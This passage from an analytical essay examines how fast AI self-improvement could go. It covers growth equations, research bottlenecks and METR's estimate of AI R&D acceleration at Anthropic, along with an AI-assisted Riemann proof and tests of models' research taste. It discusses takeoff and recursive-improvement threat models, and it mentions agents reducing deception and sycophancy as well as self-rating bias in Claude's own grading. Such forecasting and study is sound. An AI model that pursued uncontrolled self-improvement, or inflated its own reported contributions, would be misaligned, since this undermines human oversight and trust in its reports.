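Byrnes, who expects a single undiscovered algorithm to lead to superintelligence, reached a similar conclusion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, have added less than a tenfold gain, or about 30 percent a year. He infers that researchers may quickly get most of the available efficiency out of a new idea. If so, a future insight could soon reach nearly its full power, which would support his prediction of a sudden takeoff. He warns that this one case is not strong evidence.

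The list of large ideas may also be longer than Gundlach and colleagues thought. They credited mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, with a fixed twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later studies that estimated 7-fold and 20-fold gains and found that the gain grows with computing power.

Other results fit Hanson's view better. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han trained small models with the methods and public data of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data produced a 12-fold gain and better model designs only a 3.7-fold gain. The data improved because people collected more of the web, extracted the text more carefully and filtered out more bad material, which is the kind of gradual work Hanson has in mind. Patel and Han caution that filtering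 may matter less for large models. They also think the main benefit of better designs was to make very large training runs possible, which their small experiments could not measure.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the answer depends on the starting date. The transformer contributed far more than anything else since the LSTM, but it came before 2019, so smaller improvements account for most of the progress counted from that year.

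Computing power may have mattered more than either large or small insights. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Improvements shared across the industry made training about 7.5 times as efficient, while the computing power used to train the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold. The paper attributes 80 to 90 percent of the performance of leading models to computing power. Its method counts only a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, so the results are weak evidence about later training for reasoning.

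Estimates of the overall speed of progress vary even more. The Epoch AI author guesses that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, but considers anything from twofold to fiftyfold plausible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Researchers know more about which ideas mattered than about their combined effect.

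### Whether reasoning was one insight

After the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, companies began using reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to teach models to write out long chains of reasoning. Forethought considers this probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the past few years. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress came from additional training alone.

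Reasoning models were built mostly from old ideas, although they look like the result of one large insight. Reinforcement learning is decades old, programmers had long used automatic tests to check code, and by 2022 researchers knew that models did better on hard problems when they wrote out the steps. Companies then had to produce many suitable problems and keep the training stable, which took a lot of ordinary engineering.

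The method also needed better base models, because a model can learn from its successes only if it sometimes succeeds. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts at a problem. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the model has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding at least once, but if each has a 1 percent chance, at least one success is almost certain. Years of gradual improvement to base models could therefore have turned a method that did not work into one that worked very well.

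Reasoning can count as one insight or many, since a single recipe produced a large gain but depended on earlier advances. Nobody has published a breakdown comparable to the one for the transformer. Forethought thinks the benefit probably grows with scale, but acknowledges that the evidence is inconclusive.

### How hindsight changes the count

The same history can look like one insight or many, depending on whether someone measures the result or counts the steps that led to it. A reader of Hanson's post on lumpiness used the atomic bomb as an example. Many of the improvements that led to it added nothing to the largest explosion anyone could produce, because none of them alone gave a working bomb. Together they raised the yield from zero to about 22 kilotons of TNT, so a chart of explosive power shows one jump even though the work took years of separate steps.

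The transformer has a similar history. Its designers built it around attention, which translation researchers had used since 2014 to find the relevant words in a text. They combined it with techniques for training deep networks that others had published in 2015 and 2016. Gundlach and colleagues compare the LSTM with the finished transformer, with no designs in between, so their method assigns the whole 352-fold gain to a single transition and cannot show how many ideas went into it.

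A single large insight can also be mistaken for steady progress. In an example from Byrnes, researchers adopt the transformer in 2018 and then change only the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold by 2025, a standard analysis would report seven years of steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody had improved the algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem in their own numbers. One series of models appeared to improve by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

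Researchers could make the count fairer by deciding what counts as one idea before measuring any gains. They could list every published change between the LSTM and the transformer, then train a model with each combination at several scales. If most of the gain appeared only when all the changes were combined, it would be hard to credit any one of them alone.

### What would favor each side

Hanson's citation test is easy to run, and his prediction would fail if citations were distributed far more unequally in machine learning than in other fields. A more direct test would hold computing power fixed for several years. If many modest changes steadily made models more efficient, that would support Hanson. Long periods of little progress, broken by rare large gains, would support the view that AI depends on a few insights.

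Someone could also train LSTMs and transformers with a thousand times the compute that Gundlach and colleagues used. If the gap between them stopped growing, the transformer would no longer account for such a large share of past progress, and the best measurement in favor of a few large insights would no longer support that view.

Another test will come with the next idea as important as the transformer. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if one company used it to pull far ahead on many kinds of work and rivals with as many chips could not catch up for years. If rivals matched the company within months, that would fit Hanson's expectation that progress spreads, even if the idea was very large. Byrnes's prediction would look stronger if the first working version soon came close to the best anyone could build, and weaker if researchers needed another decade of small improvements to get there.

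## What a missing piece does to the speed of self-improvement

How much a gap in AI's abilities would slow a takeoff depends on where the gap falls in the feedback loop, so we can't estimate it by counting past insights. Economists have an equation for this loop, which we can use to work out when a missing piece would only slow self-improvement and when it would stop it.

### The growth equation

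The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth, and several authors have since applied it to AI. Ord writes it like this:

dA/dt = δ × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. L is the amount of research labor, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by about 62 percent. β is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes a team of fixed size 32 percent longer than the one before.

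A fixed team of people therefore always slows down. AI changes this if it can do the research itself, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research labor then equals computing power, C, times efficiency, so L = CA. With computing power held fixed, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ × C<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>r</sup>, where r = 1 + λ − β

The outcome now depends on whether r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β. If it is, each improvement adds enough AI researchers to more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find, as Good's argument requires. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

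| β | r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 8 weeks | 4.7 years |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1 | 0.7 | 6.5 years | 30 years |

AI does all the research in every row, but progress speeds up only in the first row. Cunningham and colleagues also argue that full automation of AI research is not enough for an explosion.

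Ord adds that this is a model of an efficiency explosion, since A measures how efficiently an AI works rather than how intelligent it is. An AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound. There is no agreed way to include intelligence in the equation.

### Explosive growth without an infinite end

In the first row of the table, the doublings keep getting shorter, and infinitely many of them would fit into about 5.3 years. The curve has a vertical asymptote, a date by which it would pass every finite level. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach that point, and he finds that for growth even to head toward it would take more than recent models suggest.

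The asymptote comes from the form of the equation. Suppose each AI researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. Efficiency then grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every future date.

Each round of self-improvement takes time because a company has to design, train and test a new AI before that AI can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it never falls below one month, there can be at most 12 generations a year. Each adds a finite amount, so AI capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains.

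An asymptote requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many generations finish by some fixed date. Halving the time with each generation is quick enough, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. But if each generation takes 12 months divided by its number (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), a hundred generations take a little over five years, a thousand take seven and a half, and the total keeps growing without limit. The size of each gain matters little, and gains can even shrink from one generation to the next, as long as their total has no upper limit.

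Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades, and improving the main training run of a model takes months. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the software that gives it tools and instructions, but that software is a small part of what makes it good at research, so those gains would soon run out.

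He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Growth would start at the pace of human research and accelerate as AI took over and generation times fell. Once generation times could fall no further, growth would settle at a much faster but steady exponential pace, then finally level off. Someone who saw capabilities grow by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after could not conclude that they were heading for a vertical asymptote, because growth rates that rise this way never produce one.

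This does little to ease worries about a takeoff. Ord points out that even if AI only made research ten times faster and the pace never rose further, the world would get a decade of progress every year. His results also give another reason why early progress is a limited guide to later progress, since weak returns could become stronger and strong returns could become weaker.

### One step that stays slow

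Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and people have to spend 10 of them deciding which experiments are worth running because AI lacks the judgment. Even if AI finished all the other work instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so research could go at most ten times as fast.

In general, if a share f of the work cannot go any faster and nothing can replace it, the total speed-up cannot exceed 1/f. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI does the rest of the work s times as fast, the total speed-up is:

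1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

| Share of work that stays slow | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A missing piece is hard to notice at first. If 10 percent of the work stays slow and AI does the rest twice as fast, research goes 1.8 times as fast instead of twice as fast. But however fast AI later does the rest, the same 10 percent would keep research from going more than ten times as fast. A laboratory that sees no bottleneck today therefore has only weak evidence that it won't hit one later.

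Whether a tenfold limit on the speedup makes a takeoff slow depends on how much research remains. Suppose human researchers alone would need 20 years to get from human-level AI to something far beyond it. With a twofold limit, this would still take at least ten years, and with a tenfold limit, at least two. To finish in six months, research would have to go 40 times as fast, so no more than 2.5 percent of the work could stay at human speed.

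The speed-up would also fade. Once research reaches its limit, better AI no longer speeds it up, but ideas keep getting harder to find. In the example with β at 0.4, the exponent on A falls from 1.3 to 0.6. Suppose efficiency was tripling every year, AI suddenly makes research ten times as fast, and nobody adds chips or staff. There would be a large burst of progress but not an explosion, and the pace would return to its original level after about two years. By then the field would have made as much progress as it would have made in a little over five years at the old rate.

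### When something else can fill the gap

The 1/f limit holds only if nothing can substitute for the missing piece, and that assumption is often too strict. A team with too few chips can choose its experiments more carefully, and a team with poor judgment can run more experiments and see what works.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2 and chips become 10 percent cheaper relative to researchers, a company will use roughly 20 percent more chips per researcher. If σ is zero, the company needs the two in fixed proportions whatever they cost. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies this to AI research, which it treats as a combination of thinking and computing power for experiments. In its formula, if AI supplies unlimited thinking while computing power stays fixed,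 the largest possible speed-up depends on σ and on how much weight computing power has in research.

| σ | Largest speed-up if computing power has 10% of the weight | If it has 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 100 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 16 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The row for 0.5 matches the 1/f limit. A modest increase in σ raises the limit enormously, so a critic who finds a bottleneck also has to show that AI could not work around it.

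Even without a limit on research effort, growth may not explode. In the example with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.4, r stays at 1.3 if σ is above 1. If σ is 1 and computing power has half the weight, r drops to 0.95, just short of an explosion. If σ is below 1, r eventually drops to 0.6. Whitfill and Wu conclude that an explosion from software alone is plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below.

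Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From this they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that thinking can readily replace computing power. But the companies' largest models also grew, so testing an idea on a nearly full-sized model became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted large experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate was −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more large experiments.

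The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also thin, with only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments. Assuming the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but the estimates could be badly off if it changed.

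The disagreement is mainly about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, a company can run a thousand of them for the price of one full-size test. An AI that was better than people at predicting large-scale results from small tests would ease the bottleneck without any new chips. But much of the transformer's advantage appeared only at large scale, which is a reason to doubt that small tests are reliable.

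Tasks, as well as chips, can be bottlenecks. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti study economies with weak links, where output depends heavily on the tasks that improve most slowly. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that in such an economy, each extra AI worker adds less than the last because output is limited by tasks that only people can do, so growth trails off. The article's own threshold for explosive growth is only 13 percent of tasks automated, but that calculation leaves out weak links.

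The article also describes how automating new tasks quickly enough can get around the problem. Suppose people still have to do 10 percent of AI research, which limits the speed-up to a factor of ten. If AI learns to do half of the remaining work each year, the limit rises to 20 after one year and 40 after two. A permanently missing piece can therefore lead to a very different takeoff from one that shrinks every year, even if the two look identical today.

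### Limits on how far AI can get

A missing piece can also limit how capable AI becomes, however fast the research goes. In a simple case from Cunningham and colleagues, training a model involves two processes that each account for half of the computing cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, the total cost would only halve, so efficiency can at most double.

The arithmetic is the same as for a research project in which half the work stays slow. But that project can go on making discoveries indefinitely at up to twice its old speed, whereas researchers who have improved one process as far as possible gain nothing more from AI until someone finds a way to improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Some spurts will be short because there is little to gain. For example, if a program uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, better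 programming can make it at most twice as fast.

Computing power could impose a similar ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme model in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the computing power available for training. An automated laboratory might then discover excellent algorithms in a month but have to wait years for enough chips to benefit from them. They suggest the real situation may be less severe. Researchers may have found so many algorithms suited to large scale because companies kept scaling up. If so, researchers could look for other kinds if chips ran short.

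Ord lists several more ceilings, including a lack of training data on some subjects, the best possible silicon chip and the best possible neural network. An intelligence explosion could stop at any of these, far below the limits of physics. He adds that even unlimited computing power might leave an AI no better than humans at tasks that nobody can score automatically.

If AI lacks a breakthrough, the effect on a takeoff depends on whether people can supply what is missing. If they can, but more slowly than AI does everything else, the gap limits the takeoff's speed. If nobody can supply it yet, the gap sets a ceiling that lasts until someone finds the insight. A takeoff could then happen in steps. AI might reach the ceiling in three months, stay there for four years, and rise rapidly again after the discovery, helped by the chips that companies had bought in the meantime. The average pace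 would look slow, but people living through either rise would have only months to react.

The effect also depends on how high the ceiling is. A ceiling that stops AI just short of doing research on its own would prevent a takeoff for as long as it lasted, but one far above human ability would come too late to prevent it.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge the self-improvement loop mostly from public models and company statements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two or three full-time employees spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

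METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

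METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. He also cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

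Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it was confidential and could help rivals move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR's judgment deserves some weight because METR saw the evidence and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but bottlenecks are hard to see early, even with full access.

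The shape of the curve matters as well as its average slope, because a larger model could produce a single jump in scores without any feedback loop. Anthropic introduced a larger class of model, Mythos, during the period. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone could fit such a jump, but that the unreleased ones show continuing acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well, which would mean the feedback loop is real but weaker than the headline figure suggests.

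Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
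3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the figure has to be higher still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to the calculated figure. The calculation shows how much bottlenecks already slow progress, since a tenfold gain in one input has only doubled the output. It also gives some evidence about how well other inputs can substitute for experiments, though the underlying numbers are too uncertain to settle the question. If experiments had half the weight and σ were 0.5, algorithms could never improve more than twice as fast, which is the bottom of Cotra's range. Anything higher would mean that σ is higher or that experiments have less weight.

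### How strong the loop would have to be

Less than six weeks before METR's report, Naam argued that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to illustrate the loop's strength. He expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, but sees no sign of a sudden explosion. He thinks real research is harder than the tests suggest, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

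Their own rough numbers give a smaller gap. Productivity rises about 9 percent per point on the Epoch index, but 15 percent is needed, so the loop would have to be 1.7 times stronger. The 9 percent comes from February 2025 to mid-2026, when Anthropic's public models gained 16 points and its engineers reported becoming four times as productive. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be about 2 to 4 percent per point, and the loop would need to be 3.4 to 7 times stronger. The gap widens further because experiments need chips, so research output rises less than researchers' productivity. Naam's range is therefore reasonable if people overstate how much AI helps them.

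The 15 percent threshold is just as uncertain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research effort also triples. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, which would lower the threshold in their formula to about 7 percent, so a loop at 9 percent would already sustain itself. But if total research effort has been growing much faster than assumed, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold is higher. OpenAI did report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

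METR's result contradicts Naam's claim that there are no signs of acceleration, at least at Anthropic, though he had not seen the company's internal data. The result does not refute his main argument, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. As in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, gains that halve each time add up to only about twice the first one. Research would stop accelerating once it reached twice its old pace.

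The same sum can be used to roughly compare the two estimates. A loop that has to be five to ten times stronger returns between a tenth and a fifth of each gain, so in the long run it would make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's figures imply that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would fit a loop that has to be about 2.4 times stronger. The 1.4 figure for all developers would fit one that has to be about four times stronger. This comparison assumes that progress has already settled at its new pace. When researchers start using much better tools, progress can temporarily be faster than the loop can sustain, so METR's year of data may make the loop look stronger than it is.

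Naam concedes that he could be wrong and asks for better data. Noah Smith, who published the article on his blog, calls himself agnostic and thinks the case rests on many assumptions. He also doubts the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an explosion. He may be right about where AI ends up, but governments would have far more time to respond if the progress took fifteen years rather than one.

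Two of the researchers who developed the economic model reviewed the possible bottlenecks for METR (2026) in July. They found none of the evidence overwhelming and said they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". Forecasters had been more doubtful in August 2025. Experts gave a median 20 percent chance, and superforecasters 8 percent, that the growth of effective computing power, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029.

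The two sides expect different things in 2027. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If Naam is right, the pace should level off or fall back as ideas get harder to find. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, the result would be harder to interpret, because by Cotra's reasoning AI would have to keep giving researchers more help just to maintain that pace.

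## Whether AI can find the missing insights itself

A missing insight slows a takeoff only until someone finds it. The earlier estimate of 20 years for four breakthroughs in sequence was based on an average of five years each. If AI found each one ten times as fast, all four would take two years. The argument that several hard breakthroughs would slow a takeoff therefore depends on AI being worse at finding new ideas than at the rest of research, as many of the researchers Field interviewed expected. The best evidence against that expectation comes from mathematics.

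### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number. Below a trillion there are about 37.6 billion, and the formula is off by about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis implies that such errors always stay small, at most about 1.1 million in this case. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as a claim about what is now called the zeta function. He proposed that all the points where the function equals zero lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

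In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI model, to attempt a proof. Anthropic reported that Claude failed but did prove that at least 67.2 percent of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6 percent. The resulting paper lists Claude as its author and credits the employee with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

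On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein describes running this check on all 175,187 files and finding no errors.

The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov developed around 1969 for a simpler version of the problem, counting the solutions to an equation. Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians normally use calculus to show that a zero repeats, but nobody had a good equivalent of calculus for whole numbers, so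 the method did not carry over to the original problem.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, so he steered the work toward a similar setting for the real problem. Claude then suggested a very long chain of theta lifts, a known technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each link stands in for one repeated zero. The number of links is the square root of the largest number in the sum, so a sum over the numbers up to a million needs about a thousand links. Alpöge thought this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians the most.

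The new idea was thus an unexpected way to use existing tools. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new kind of mathematics in the proof. In March, the Fields medalist Terence Tao had said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. The proof looks closer to the second. AI breakthroughs can also combine existing ideas. The transformer, for example, combined attention with training techniques that other researchers had already published.

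### How much the people contributed

Alpöge chose the starting ideas, and he had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. He could also build on other AI results. According to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6, when it released 722 manuscripts that each solved a well-known open problem. The timeline ends 41 days later with the finished proof.

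But Alpöge could not have directed every step, because the later ones used mathematics in which he has little expertise. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz calling Alpöge and Claude "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the mathematician who writes Persiflage does not know how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but guesses that both helped.

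Comparing the August and November attempts does not settle this, because by November an expert was steering, OpenAI had published new ideas, and the model may have improved. A cleaner test would run one model many times from the same starting material, with an expert, an amateur or nobody steering each run.

Even so, the proof is stronger evidence than most AI successes. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who argues that people could previously suspect AI of solving famous problems that happened to suit it, but that they had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. This is a good argument, because a test counts for more when people choose it beforehand. AlphaGo Zero was weak evidence in Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson because it wasn't chosen that way.

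Yudkowsky also expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Making better AI is a less certain case, because a Lean check gives a clear answer in hours or days and nothing in AI research is quite as clear. But Lean can check only a finished argument. Alpöge and Claude could not have used it in October to find out which unfinished idea would lead to a proof, so one or both of them had to judge which ideas to pursue. The proof therefore shows that a person and an AI can make such judgments well together, but not that the AI could have made them alone.

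People also do not yet understand the result. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who says "we don't even know why the theorem is true". An AI company could still use a training method that worked, even if nobody understood it. But knowing why a method works makes it easier to find the next one, and Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked that kind of understanding.

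### AI agents as AI researchers

Some experiments test AI directly on AI research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

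The word "well-characterized" in the title matters because each failure came with a way to measure it. With a reliable measure, an AI can outperform people by trying more ideas, even if its ideas are no better on average. Suppose the quality of research ideas follows a bell curve. The best of 28 ideas will typically be about 2 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. An AI that can generate and test a thousand ideas would therefore usually beat 28 people with one idea each. This advantage could produce real discoveries, but it disappears when nobody can tell which of the thousand ideas is best.

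In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude models were in effect rating Claude's contribution.

A grader of that kind might give Claude too much credit. If it wrongly credited Claude with 10 percent of the work that people led, a true share of about 18 percent would look like 26 percent. But the same error would have made the February estimate at least 10 percent, and it was below 1 percent. A constant bias therefore cannot explain much of the rise, though a growing one could. For instance, Claude might now write up more of the projects that people lead, which would make its part look larger.

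Even if the 26 percent estimate were exactly right, it would not show how good Claude is at finding insights, because leading a project can mean tuning the settings of an existing method, and a company has many projects like that. The estimate is better evidence that AI can manage ordinary research than that it can supply a breakthrough.

### Why research directions are hard to learn

*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a LessWrong post, describes a common argument that research taste will be hard to train because even peer reviewers often cannot tell how much an idea will matter. On this view, an idea's importance becomes clear only over time, through its effects in the real world.

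A model that practices on programming exercises can get thousands of results in an hour, while a research direction may take months to succeed or fail. The outcome also depends partly on luck, since a good direction can fail because of a coding mistake and a poor one can lead to an unrelated discovery.

Together, they make learning very slow. Suppose that 30 percent of projects succeed when someone with good judgment chooses them, and 20 percent when someone with poor judgment does. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a company would need the results of about 290 projects of each kind. If each project takes three months and the company can run 50 at once, all 580 would take about three years. A model trained on so few results would have little to learn from, and by then researchers would have moved on to other questions.

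Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, thinks people overstate how much hard-to-check tasks will hold AI back. In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026), he argues that tasks vary in how easy they are to check, with no sharp line between checkable and uncheckable ones. He expects the standard training methods to work on harder-to-check tasks too, only more slowly, and thinks AI is just a couple of years behind on them. Models also carry over some of what they learn on easy-to-check tasks. Most importantly for a takeoff, he thinks finding a better learning algorithm is probably a checkable task, since researchers can train a model with the new algorithm and see how well it does.

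Todd is right that AI research is easier to check than philosophy or politics, but his argument is strongest for ideas that help immediately in small models. The transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale, and Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to look unimpressive for a long time before it overtakes language models. An automated search that kept only ideas with good early results could discard such ideas. To avoid that, it would need enough computing power to test many ideas that look unpromising at large scale, or good judgment about which of them to test.

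### What a test on 92 pairs can show

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure that judgment in *TASTE*. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing.

With 92 pairs, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the model's real ability could be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. The model was very likely worse than the human estimate, but it is much less clear that it was better than guessing. A model that guessed at random on every pair would have about a 4 percent chance of scoring at least 60 percent. If five models all guessed at random, the chance that at least one scored that high would be about 18 percent.

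Sarah Wang (2026) reran the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance, and a third scored below it. Someone flipping a coin would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so a result slightly below 50 percent does not mean that a model has bad taste. The test is also too small to rank models that are close together. Telling a model that is right 65 percent of the time from one that is right 60 percent of the time would take about 1,500 pairs for each. But if models' research judgment had improved as fast as their mathematics, at least one of the three should probably have scored well above chance.

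The labels also limit the test because they record what experts thought of the proposals, not which proposals would have worked. Suppose the experts pick the better proposal 80 percent of the time. A model that always picked the better one would agree with them only 80 percent of the time, so it might look no better than a good human. This would matter a great deal for a model with better judgment than the experts, but it hardly matters for models that score near 50 percent, unless the experts' own choices were close to random.

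### METR's capability update

METR, which estimated how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, published an update on public models two weeks later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that those capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

METR gives people and AI systems the same tasks and measures each task's difficulty by how long people need. In its original data, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the update's additions, which include much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments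 and did worse than people.

The first of these is especially relevant because designing a good test, which is part of choosing a research direction, requires deciding what is worth knowing and how an experiment could reveal it. But a score of zero doesn't show how far short the models fell. If next year's models go from hopeless to nearly useful, they will still score zero.

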